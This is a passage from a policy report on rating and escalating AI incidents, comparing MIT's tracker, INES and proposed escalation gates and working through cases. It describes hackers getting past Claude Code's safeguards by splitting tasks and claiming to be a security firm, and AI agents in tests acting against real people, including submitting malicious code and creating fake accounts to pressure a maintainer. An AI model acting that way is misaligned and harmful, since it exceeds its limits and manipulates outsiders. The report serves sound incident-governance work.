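The current version, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, also covers psychological harm, "epistemic" harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation. The tracker is meant to help researchers and policymakers follow trends across more incidents than people could read, so its ratings do not oblige anyone to act.

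Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, presented at NIST's May 2026 workshop, gives thresholds adapted partly from the tracker's scale, so the tracker's own thresholds may differ. MIT used the adapted thresholds in a survey that asked more than 270 experts to forecast harm from AI up to 2030.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Intangible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Minimal |
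| 2, Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Limited or reversible |
| 3, Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or lasting |
| 4, Severe | 100 to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $100 billion | Systemic or irreversible |
| 5, Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion | Civilisational |

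The MIT scale puts any incident that kills between 1 and 99 people at Level 3, while INES spreads the same range over Levels 4 to 6. The MIT thresholds reserve the top levels for catastrophes far larger than a typical AI incident, which makes sense in a survey about future risks. In a record of past incidents, however, a fatal car crash and the collapse of a crowded building would usually share a level.

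### An air crash, rated step by step

The third entry in the AI Incident Database is about a Lion Air flight that crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the Boeing 737 MAX's flight software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Few people would call that software AI, but the database also includes other automated systems.

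*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tracker, which Mylius developed, rates incidents. A language model first reads all the reports about an incident, summarises them and lists the harms in each category. For this crash, the main harm is physical harm to the passengers and crew.

In a separate step, the model rates the severity of each harm. It receives only the list, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. By the thresholds in the table, 189 deaths are too many for Level 3 and far too few for Level 5, so the physical rating is Level 4. The crash involved no malicious content or breach of privacy, so those categories get Level 1. The model also writes a short reason for each decision that a person can check.

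*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reproduces a few rows of the tracker's data, which show Level 4 for the crash's direct physical harm. Each incident has 30 ratings, because each of the ten categories is rated separately for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the model infers from the account. The tracker can also sort incidents by their highest rating in any category, which for this crash would be at least 4.

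The database's second entry is about a robot in an Amazon warehouse that punctured a can of bear repellent in December 2018, after which twenty-four workers went to hospital. Nobody died, and the tracker rates the direct physical harm at Level 2, labelled "Minor" in the survey's table. Under the European Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act, a single hospital admission counts as serious harm to health. A reader who saw an AI incident called both "serious" and "minor" could reasonably conclude that one rater had made a mistake, although both had applied their own definitions correctly.

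### What the scores show

Most of the tracker's ratings are at the lowest level. In the June 2026 data that Giudici and colleagues analysed, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78 percent) were at Level 1 for direct financial harm, and ten were at Level 5. Direct ratings tended to be highest for malicious content and lowest for environmental damage. According to an earlier page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only one incident had scored above Level 1 for direct environmental damage.

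A Level 1 rating is hard to interpret because it can mean that an incident cost someone $500, that it cost nothing, or that no journalist asked about the cost.

Each of the ten incidents at Level 5 would have cost more than $100 billion by the survey's thresholds. Few AI incidents can have cost that much, except perhaps through a fall in share prices, so either the tracker's own threshold is much lower or some of the ratings are too high.

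Giudici and colleagues calculate how unevenly each category's ratings are spread over the five levels, and environmental harm has the highest index, at 0.461. They suggest that categories with high values may deserve a closer look when governments or companies set priorities, though they warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity. Environmental harm ranks highest because almost all of its ratings are negligible. If every one were at Level 1, the formula would give 0.462.

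### Do raters agree?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of the ratings. Two people with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and independently rated each incident for ten types of harm, making 100 pairs of ratings. Their agreement, measured with a weighted kappa, was 0.31, which is only "fair" by the usual guidelines. A weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises a gap of three levels much more than a gap of one.

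The two raters then discussed their differences and settled on a joint rating for each harm. Several language models agreed with the joint ratings at least as well as the two people had initially agreed with each other. This is good evidence that a model can replace a single human rater, but it does not show that either the model or the human is reliable. Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all the ratings are the same, as they probably were here, and ten incidents are too few for a firm conclusion.

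Other checks gave similar results. Mylius's spot checks suggested that the model's rating differed from a human rater's by one or two levels in about 20 percent of incidents, more often in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares a model's ratings with those of three or four people on injuries from self-driving vehicles and on chatbots. It calls the comparison a sanity check, with too few raters to establish that the model is as good as a human rater.

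The model's classifications also need to be consistent across runs. When the MIT researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its classifications 94 percent of the time on average, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 69 percent of the time. The researchers plan to reclassify the whole database with an updated model. That should improve the ratings, but anyone who compares figures from before and after may mistake an effect of the new model for a change in the incidents.

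### Rating from press reports

An INES rater can ask the plant for its maintenance records, but the tracker's model has only what people submitted to the database, much of it from journalists who had no access to the company's internal information. For 44 of the incidents that CSET rated by hand, it was unclear whether harm had occurred or the event was a near miss.

Larger collections have the same problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, taken from three public databases. For 112 of them, the reports had too little detail to support one of the paper's two kinds of harm category. Coders agreed only moderately (kappa 0.58) on which incidents to flag for their worst case. The INES method for near misses relies on judging how bad an event could have been, which is even harder for someone who does not know what safeguards were in place.

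Press reports can also make an incident look worse than it was, because the database accepts alleged harm. If a plaintiff claims that a chatbot caused a death and a court later finds that it did not, a rating based on the first news story will be too high. Underestimates are probably more common, since most people who lose money to voice-cloning scams never appear in the news. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats its report-based estimates of harm as lower bounds. This resembles the IAEA's "at least Level 3", and "at least" would be a sensible label for any severity rating that depends on news reports.

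Voluntary reporting also makes counts of incidents by severity level hard to interpret. A rise in reported severe incidents may mean that AI is doing more damage, or only that journalists are more interested in it. For this reason, the MIT AI Risk Initiative tells users to treat the tracker's trends as indicative.

### Different harms on one ladder

Mylius does not claim that a level means the same in every category. Level 4 for privacy is more severe than Level 3 for privacy, but it need not be as bad as Level 4 for physical harm. The tracker's chart nevertheless groups the two together, because it shows each incident's highest rating in any category. Any escalation test that applies to Level 4 regardless of category does the same.

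The survey's thresholds imply a dollar value for a death, and that value changes between levels. Level 3 begins at one death or $1 million, and Level 4 at 100 deaths or $100 million, so both equate a death with $1 million. Level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which equates a death with $100,000. Probably no one intended a life to be worth a tenth as much in a larger catastrophe. The figures are round numbers that look reasonable within each column.

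California's law weighs deaths against financial losses differently from the survey. Its definition of a catastrophic risk treats more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as comparable to more than $1 billion in damage. Under the survey's thresholds, 51 deaths would be Level 3 and a loss of just over $1 billion would be Level 4.

Gomez and colleagues accept that any shared scale for deaths, distress and political manipulation involves value judgements, and they note that easily counted harms tend to get more attention. INES, which gives Goiânia and Three Mile Island the same rating, has a milder version of this problem. A partial remedy is to publish the harm category with the level, as in "Level 4 for financial loss", so that readers don't mistake the rating for a death toll.

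### Harms without measurable levels

Perset and Aranda include psychological harm in their definition of an incident but say it can be harder to assess and quantify than physical harm. Deaths and financial losses can be counted, but there is no agreed unit for the distress of a person whose face appears in a fake sexual image, or for dependence on a chatbot.

Gomez and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their escalation criteria on real cases. In one, users of the chatbot Grok had created huge numbers of sexual images of people, including minors, without their consent. In another, people who talked to chatbots had suffered psychological harm, and some had reportedly gone to hospital or died. Each case reached Level 3 in several categories, but neither reached Level 4 in any category when the team used numerical descriptions of the levels. Those descriptions did not cover the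 main harms, which were distress, dependence and loss of dignity. The scale also had no way to combine several Level 3 ratings into a higher one.

Adding the ratings together would be a poor solution because distress, loss of privacy and malicious content can all describe the same harm to the same person, which a sum would count three times. The tracker's new psychological category is a better solution, as long as raters can tell its levels apart.

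Raters could do that by judging severity from outcomes they can check, as the medicines guideline does. An incident that led someone to need hospital treatment for a mental illness could then rank above one that caused only temporary upset. This test would miss people who suffered badly without seeing a doctor.

Gomez and colleagues would also raise the severity level when the victim is vulnerable. A sexual deepfake of a child is legally more serious than one of an adult, and a chatbot that encourages a delusion is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis. Developers already try to estimate users' ages and spot signs of mental illness, so they may have some of the information this requires, but someone rating an incident from a news story often will not.

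### China's guide and the coming standards

In September 2025, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

The guide divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Companies should prepare and monitor before they have an incident to grade, and the guide recommends automatic, real-time checks on a model's inputs and outputs. After an incident, they should assess how well they responded.

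The guide only makes recommendations, unlike China's binding rules on cybersecurity incidents. An AI incident can fall under those rules, for example if someone tampers with a chatbot and leaks the personal data of two million people.

An international standard for incident reports is also being drafted. Garris told the NIST workshop in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that the working draft had 36 data elements in five groups, with a target date of October 2027. The largest group describes the incident and its harm. The draft builds on the OECD's 29 questions and is meant to stay compatible with them. The standard will not specify who must report which incidents, or to whom.

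The draft defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm". This includes near misses, which the OECD calls hazards. If the final standard keeps the OECD's options for severity, a company could have to report an "incident" and then select "hazard" as its severity.

The NIST workshop did little to settle how to rate incidents. Raunak and Cihon's opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (2026), divided incidents into attacks on AI systems, such as model theft, and harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. They proposed work on how to respond to each, but not on a severity scale. Thompson's list of gaps for NIST to fill included the more basic question of what should count as an incident, a hazard or a near miss. The federal guidance that followed in October also left severity scores for later.

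*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that there is still no standardised system for classifying AI incidents and no widely adopted one for tracking near misses. Unlike INES, the OECD, CSET and MIT scales do not rate a near miss by the number of safety layers that remained. Rating one this way requires knowing which safeguards failed and which held, and usually only the company that runs the system has that information.

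## Criteria for escalating AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues attach a consequence to a Level 4 rating on the MIT scale, which has none of its own, as part of an eight-step test for whether an AI incident needs a response from more than one country. The test has three possible outcomes. *Escalate* means that countries have to coordinate, *alert* means that other countries should get information or help, and *discard* means that no international response is needed, although the company or its own government may still have much to do.

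### The eight gates

An assessor works through the gates in order and stops at the first one that settles the outcome.

| Gate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? | If not, discard. If nobody can tell yet, keep the incident and investigate |
| 2. Scope | Does the applicable law exclude this use of AI? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Did an AI system give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did someone take the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down? | Any yes: escalate |
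| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Severity | Has the harm in any one category reached Level 4 or 5? | If so, escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two or more countries? If not, is it spreading across borders? | Harm in two countries: escalate. Spreading: escalate if containing it takes action abroad or the harm is irreversible, otherwise alert |
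| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | If so, escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Would a narrowly averted incident have reached Level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? | Yes to both: alert. Otherwise discard |

Severity determines the outcome at gate 5. The assessor considers severity again at gate 8, this time rating the harm that nearly happened. A near miss can lead only to an alert, much as INES rates near misses no higher than Level 3.

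The immediate triggers apply regardless of severity, like the rule that governments must always notify WHO of certain diseases. In the hypothetical theft of model weights, the incident would escalate on 1 March, the day the company discovered it, if the model was dangerous enough.

The pattern gate follows DORA's aggregation rule, but with shorter windows. Incidents count as related if they share a technical component and occur within about 30 days of each other. The window is 60 days for similar uses or users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different companies' models, because those reports take longer to collect. A window can close too early. Investigators took months or years to link the parts of one Russian influence campaign, and the test cannot reopen an expired window.

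The assessor rates irreversibility by estimating *D*, the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). The assessor makes separate estimates for stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and restoring society. Suppose someone plants false material in a model's training data. The company can block the source at once, so *D* is close to 0 for stopping the harm, but it may be close to 1 for restoring the model's technical state if retraining would cost too much.

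Early on, the assessor uses the highest value of *D* that fits the first reports. Environmental economics supports keeping the option to act until more is known when damage may be permanent and its extent is uncertain. The IAEA's "at least Level 3" gives a lower limit instead. In practice the exact value of *D* hardly matters, because the gate depends only on whether *D* is above zero, and a single death puts it above zero.

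As written, the rules would escalate too many incidents. If a faulty AI system killed 120 patients in one country's hospitals, the incident would escalate at Level 4 even if that country needed no help. Yet Gomez and colleagues say a severe incident is a domestic matter if one country can handle it. The rules would also escalate an incident in which a chatbot's bad tax advice cost one person in France and another in Spain €40 each, because there would be confirmed harm in two countries.

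These rules come from the longer of two papers on the test. In the shorter paper's summary, an incident instead needs both Level 4 and cross-border spread to escalate at these gates, and cross-border spread alone leads to an alert. That version handles both examples better.

### Ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the test to ten incidents, as in a tabletop exercise. For each incident, they worked out whether it would have escalated, at which gate and on what evidence, then changed some of the facts to see whether the outcome changed. The gates below follow their detailed results.

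| Incident | Outcome | Deciding gate |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of Grok make sexual images of people without consent | Escalate | Spread |
| Researchers find an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Spread |
| A coding agent publishes an attack on a software maintainer who rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
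| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unknown | Discard | Cause |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Scope |
| OpenAI reportedly does not alert police to a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | Cause |
| Russian military intelligence funds a campaign of AI-made fake news | Escalate | Severity |
| A linked network plants propaganda for AI models to train on | Escalate | Severity |

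The Moltbook case is a good example of the near-miss gate. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents that could spend money. The company secured the database within hours of being told. The actual harm was Level 2 or 3, but a thief could have raised it to Level 4 or 5, and other agent platforms might have the same weakness.

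Other results are harder to reconcile with the rules. Nobody knew whether AI had played a part in the ricin plot, and under the cause gate, assessors should keep such incidents under investigation rather than discard them. Nobody had identified the coding agent's operator or underlying model, yet the assessors concluded that the developer could intervene. The trigger applies whenever that ability is *unconfirmed*, so on a literal reading, the case should have escalated at gate 3.

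The scope gate excluded the military targeting incident, which was probably the most severe of the ten. Gomez and colleagues suggest a "refer out" route for such cases, so that someone at least records them.

The researchers chose the cases and judged the results themselves, without an independent panel or an agreed set of right answers, so five escalations out of ten is not a detection rate. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and they want exercises with policymakers, developers and the public. The last two cases also overlap, since the planted propaganda was part of the wider Russian campaign.

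The selection leaves two larger gaps. First, none of the ten incidents set off an immediate trigger in the detailed results, although one did in a variation where AI had definitely helped with the ricin. Second, no incident was discarded for being too minor, because all three discards came at the cause or scope gates. The exercise therefore gives almost no evidence about how often the test would raise a false alarm.

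### Did two clusters reach Level 4?

In their shorter paper, Gomez and colleagues write that the Grok images and the psychological harm both escalated at the severity gate after the assessors added up the harm in each cluster. But that gate requires Level 4 in at least one category, and neither cluster reached it.

The longer paper mostly resolves the contradiction. It attributes both escalations to cross-border spread and calls the severity gate "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm. This matches the detailed results for the images, where the combined severity was Level 3 and the case escalated because of good evidence of harm abroad, including investigations by regulators in twelve jurisdictions.

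The psychological harm case fits the criteria less clearly. The detailed results give it a combined Level 4, based on deaths, hospital admissions and about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users with risk factors such as signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts. If the harm in one category was Level 4, the case should have escalated at the severity gate. Otherwise, it depended on the spread gate, where the evidence is weaker because most of the confirmed cases come from American reports and the researchers infer harm elsewhere from the chatbots' worldwide use. The case qualifies for escalation because the harm is still spreading, the spread crosses borders, and some of the harm, the deaths, is irreversible.

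The number of escalations and alerts depends on which rule is used. Under the shorter paper's summary, the images would have counted as an alert, because they were a Level 3 incident that crossed borders. There would then be four escalations and three alerts, or three escalations and four alerts if the psychological harm was also Level 3.

### Four reasons for missed incidents

Gomez and colleagues blame under-detection on four patterns in the design of current rules. One is waiting for confirmed harm, which a developer often cannot see. Another is assessing incidents one at a time, even though a single fake image might be Level 2 or 3 while millions of them do far more damage.

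They also object to legal tests that nobody can apply quickly. The EU AI Act covers breaches of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To use this as a trigger, someone would first have to list the obligations, decide what would breach each one and find signs of a breach in a developer's data. California's numerical thresholds are easier to apply, but they are so high that a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall well below them.

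The remaining pattern is to treat a continuing harm as an event. Psychological harm from chatbots has no clear start or end, so there is no single incident to report. Once an assessor finds that the harm crosses borders, the same will be true every week. Assessors applying the test can then either escalate the harm permanently, which soon makes the escalation meaningless, or ignore it.

They propose monitoring such harms against a *tolerance*, an agreed limit on how far the rate may move from normal. Banks handle card fraud this way. Some fraud happens every day, and a bank raises the alarm only when losses exceed the expected range.

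Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and 70,000 of them, or 0.07 percent, normally show signs of a mental health crisis. The company and its regulator agree on a tolerance of 0.08 percent. After an update, the figure rises to 0.1 percent for two weeks. The company must report the increase of 30,000 people, even though it cannot identify any single conversation as an incident.

Companies need common definitions and continuous measurements before anyone can set a tolerance for chatbot harms. OpenAI has published the share of weekly users with certain risk factors. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations and found a severe potential for "disempowerment", such as a distorted sense of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Because one figure counts users and the other counts conversations, nobody can tell from them which company's chatbot does more harm. Gomez and Machado's *When should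 an AI incident trigger an international response* includes setting acceptable baselines for such harms in the immediate next step.

A tolerance can make the existing harm look acceptable, and a company that looks harder for distressed users will find more of them and seem to be getting worse. If the baseline moves with recent data, a slow rise may never count as abnormal. Gomez and colleagues also propose reporting sustained increases and the crossing of fixed thresholds, which should catch a slow rise if the thresholds stay fixed.

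### Who would decide?

Gomez and colleagues do not settle who would run their test. A single developer can reliably check only whether incidents share a technical cause. Finding the same behaviour in several companies' models would take a central body with data from all of them. Chatham House suggests that existing institutions could prepare for parts of this job. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could develop protocols for cross-border incidents. Neither has a role in AI incidents equivalent to that of WHO's Director-General in health emergencies.

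*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write and practise escalation protocols and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It also recommends that governments work with developers and others to agree on a definition of these incidents and criteria for detecting them, and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

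The AI developer's own staff would raise the alarm, as staff do at an American nuclear plant, but without action levels that a regulator can inspect. A developer with only an internal protocol could set its threshold too high. Somani and colleagues also recommend disclosure channels and whistleblower protection, which would give employees another way to raise the alarm if managers did not.

The term "loss of control" lacks a shared meaning. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) observes that policymakers have to act without a usable definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These could give early notice, but they would make poor emergency triggers by themselves because they would be met constantly. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have already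 demonstrated scheming, deception and resistance to shutdown in AI systems.

### When a safety claim fails

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in the case. This criterion uses neither harm thresholds nor a general definition of danger.

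For example, a developer might state in writing that its model cannot meaningfully help someone without cybersecurity expertise to attack critical infrastructure, then discover that the model is coaching such a person through an attack on an electricity substation. This contradicts the developer's statement, so the developer has to report it even if no one loses power, and does not have to estimate the damage.

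The developer decides whether a claim has been weakened and must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency decides whether an emergency response is necessary and, if so, coordinates it. In Ortega's example, a developer takes six hours to report that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to employees of the electricity grid operator. The agency warns the operator, and 20 days later it begins to investigate how the attacker got past the model's safeguards. It can then order other developers to test for the same weakness.

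Ortega argues that the test would limit false positives and spare developers unnecessary work, since most events weaken no claim, but this depends on what developers claim. If a developer claims that its safeguards are "robust", every successful way of getting round them could count as weakening that claim. Ortega recognises that developers also have an incentive to claim very little, so that they have less to report, and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims. But deciding whether an event weakens a broad claim takes the kind of judgement that the test was meant to avoid, and the proposal sets no standard of evidence for showing that a claim has been weakened.

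While an over-optimistic safety case lowers the rating of a near miss on INES, under this proposal it would lead to more reports, because more events would contradict it. This is useful if the agency checks what developers leave out. But the proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would not have covered a breakout by a purely internal model.

### Are early triggers worth the false alarms?

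Gomez and colleagues propose escalating an incident before it causes harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The theft of a dangerous model's weights would probably meet all three conditions.

Gomez and colleagues concede that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless alarm and reduce confidence in the process. The FDA's many uninformative drug reports suggest the risk is real, especially for an office as small as the EU's, but they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate for AI.

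How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the response to each report. Suppose a real warning gives the authorities a one-in-ten chance of preventing €1 billion in damage, making it worth €100 million on average. If each report costs only €20,000 in staff time, reporting is worthwhile even if only 1 in 5,000 reports is real. If the authorities also take a widely used model offline after every report, which costs €50 million each time, at least half the reports must be real. These figures are invented, and they don't account for officials ceasing to pay attention after many false alarms. But they show why a trigger can be early and imprecise if it leads only to a phone call and a quick check by someone competent.

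The immediate triggers would work better if notification were separate from the decision to coordinate internationally. At present, meeting a trigger leads straight to international coordination, which takes more effort than a call. A developer could instead notify one national contact at once, and that office could decide within hours whether other countries needed to act.

The three triggers also differ in how many false alarms they would produce. Weight theft is probably rare, and a regulator could list in advance which models are dangerous enough to count. Help with weapons is harder to judge, because a student and a terrorist may ask similar questions, and it takes an expert to tell whether the answer was "expert-level" help.

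The loss-of-control trigger needs the most revision. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot correct or shut down the copies on other people's computers. Under a literal reading of the trigger, any incident caused by such a copy would escalate, however trivial. A narrower trigger could require that an AI system is acting against its operator's instructions and that neither the operator nor the developer has stopped it within a set time, say 30 minutes. Staff on duty could check the time limit against a clock, as nuclear plant staff do when a plant loses power.

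## Applying a nuclear-style scale to four AI incidents

Gomez and colleagues designed a test that can help governments decide whether to coordinate. Unlike a scale modelled on INES, it does not give the public a severity level. The INES-style scale below is an illustration to try the idea on four real cases, and no regulator or company uses it.

### The test scale

The scale has three areas adapted from INES. The first, harm to people and society, is much the same as in INES. Loss of control over a model or its weights replaces damage inside a nuclear facility, and weakened safeguards replace defence in depth. As on INES, the highest rating in any area sets the incident's level.

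| Level | Harm to people and society | Loss of control over a model or its weights | Weakened safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 1,000 deaths | No criterion | No criterion |
| 4 | 10 to 1,000 deaths, or serious harm to more than 100,000 victims | Thieves have the weights of a model that could help to kill thousands, or such a model is acting on its own and nobody can stop it | No criterion |
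| 3 | 1 to 9 deaths, or serious harm to 100 to 100,000 victims | A model is still acting against outsiders 24 hours after its operator noticed, or thieves have the weights of any other frontier model | None left |
| 2 | Serious harm to fewer than 100 victims | A model acts against outsiders on its own initiative, and the operator stops it within 24 hours of noticing | One left |
| 1 | Minor harm | A model breaks its limits but affects nobody outside | Two left |
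| 0 | None | None | Three or more left |

Some rules go with the table:

- Serious harm means an injury that needs hospital treatment, a sexual image made without the person's consent, or the loss of a home or livelihood. An organisation counts as one victim if someone steals its confidential data or it cannot operate for a day.
- Harms with the same cause count together.
- Malicious acts count.
- The safeguards column assumes that the worst likely harm was Level 4 or 5. If it was lower, the rating in that column drops by one.
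- A discovery is a hazard, not an event, and has no level.

The thresholds are round numbers, set before the ratings below but with the four cases already known. The exercise can therefore show problems with a scale like this, but not how well it would work on other incidents.

| Case | Level | Report legally due? | Escalation warranted? | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | 2 | Probably not | Yes | The methods, two months after detection |
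| Sexualised images from Grok | At least 3 | Arguably, in the EU | Yes, within the first day | The images themselves, then outside estimates |
| UK AI Security Institute test | 2, possibly 3 | Probably not | Yes, inside the institute, with a warning to other testers | The main facts, within a week |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | None | No | Yes | That a problem exists, but not which systems it affects |

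### An espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its coding agent. In November, it reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used the agent against about 30 organisations worldwide. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers got past the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and telling the model it was working for a security firm.

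Fewer than 100 organisations lost data, so the campaign is Level 2 for harm. The model did what its users asked, so loss of control is Level 0. One safeguard, the company's account monitoring, eventually worked, so the third area does not raise the level. Gomez and colleagues put the same campaign at Level 4 or above on MIT's five-level scale. The ratings probably differ because the test scale counts victims without considering who they are. This is hard to defend, because it gives a breach at a ministry the same weight as one at a shop.

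The IAEA excludes malicious acts from INES. An AI scale with the same exclusion would leave out this campaign, the Grok images and every cloned-voice scam. But including attacks makes safeguards harder to count, because the INES method is based on safeguards failing by chance. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and can then reuse the wording that worked. A rater should give little credit to a safeguard that an attacker can test repeatedly without anyone noticing.

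Anthropic was probably not required by any AI law to report the campaign. California's law was not yet in force, and it would not have applied anyway because it covers a model deceiving its developer, whereas in this case the hackers deceived the model. The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply, so whether the duty applied depends partly on which model the hackers used.

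Escalation was still warranted because the targets were in several countries and Anthropic was in the best position to see that the attacks were connected. Over about ten days, the company closed the hackers' accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It told the public later, which makes sense when an attacker may still be active, and did not name the victims.

### Millions of images

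In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared in underwear or sexual poses, and the results appeared publicly on the site. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. That averages more than 11,000 an hour, well above the peak in the first estimate, so the count seems to depend on who is counting and what they include.

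Rated one at a time, each image is Level 2 because it seriously harms one person. Together, the images are at least Level 3, and they reach Level 4 if they show more than 100,000 different people. If all 3 million images show real people, Level 4 requires an average of fewer than 30 images per person, which outsiders cannot easily work out.

The incident would also have passed the Level 3 threshold in under 30 minutes, because even at 30 images per person, 6,700 images an hour means more than 200 new victims an hour.

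Anyone who counts harms together must also decide when the incident ends. On 9 January, X limited the feature on its site to paying users, and several days later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. If users had found a way round the block in March, the new images would have counted as part of the old incident under the test scale's rule, because the cause was the same. The level could then never fall, and a company that had fixed most of the problem would get no credit for it.

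California's law did not require a report, since nobody died and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. In the EU, Grok's developer, xAI, had signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which arguably required it to report a breach of fundamental rights on this scale within 15 days. The grace period for older models may have applied here too, and the AI Office could not yet fine anyone.

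Anyone on X could see the problem without a report. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January and the European Commission followed on 26 January, both under laws on online platforms. A report would have been most useful if it had given the number of people in the images.

### A test that reached the real internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what the most capable models can do before they reach the public. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* says the team declared a security incident and contained it within roughly an hour. AISI had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

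Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, its normal practice at the time, and the safeguards Anthropic builds into its generally released models were off. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. In its follow-up that October, AISI (2026) said this caused no real-world harm but was "still a serious incident".

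The incident would be Level 0 on a scale that measured only harm, or Level 1 if the maintainer's wasted time counts. On the test scale, it is Level 2 for loss of control, because a model acted against outsiders and AISI stopped it the same day.

Weakened safeguards could raise the rating to Level 3. The maintainer may have been the main protection left between the malicious code and the software's users. Counting the maintainer as one safeguard gives Level 2. But the fake accounts were meant to wear the maintainer down, so a strict rater might not count that safeguard, which gives Level 3. Either rating drops by one level if the software had so few users that even a successful attack would have stayed below Level 4. The rater would need to know how many people use the project and whether AISI's monitoring would have caught the code in time.

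The same weakness existed elsewhere. On 30 July, two days after AISI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests run with an outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. An INES rater can add a level when one flaw could disable several protections at once. The test scale has no such rule, but it should probably have one for flaws that turn up at several laboratories in the same week.

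Britain has no AI incident reporting law. The incident does not fit California's definition either, because nobody was injured and the model tried to deceive the maintainer, not its developer. It is doubtful at best that a failed attack launched from a British government test counts as a reportable incident under the EU's Code of Practice. AISI needed to escalate the incident internally at once, and did. Other laboratories that connect hacking tests to the internet also needed a warning, but governments had little to coordinate.

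AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. The next day, the technology site Engadget ran a report headlined *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026). The headline was accurate about the behaviour but did not show how little damage it had done. A published rating of "Level 2 for loss of control, no known harm" might have made that a little clearer.

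### A discovery with nothing to rate

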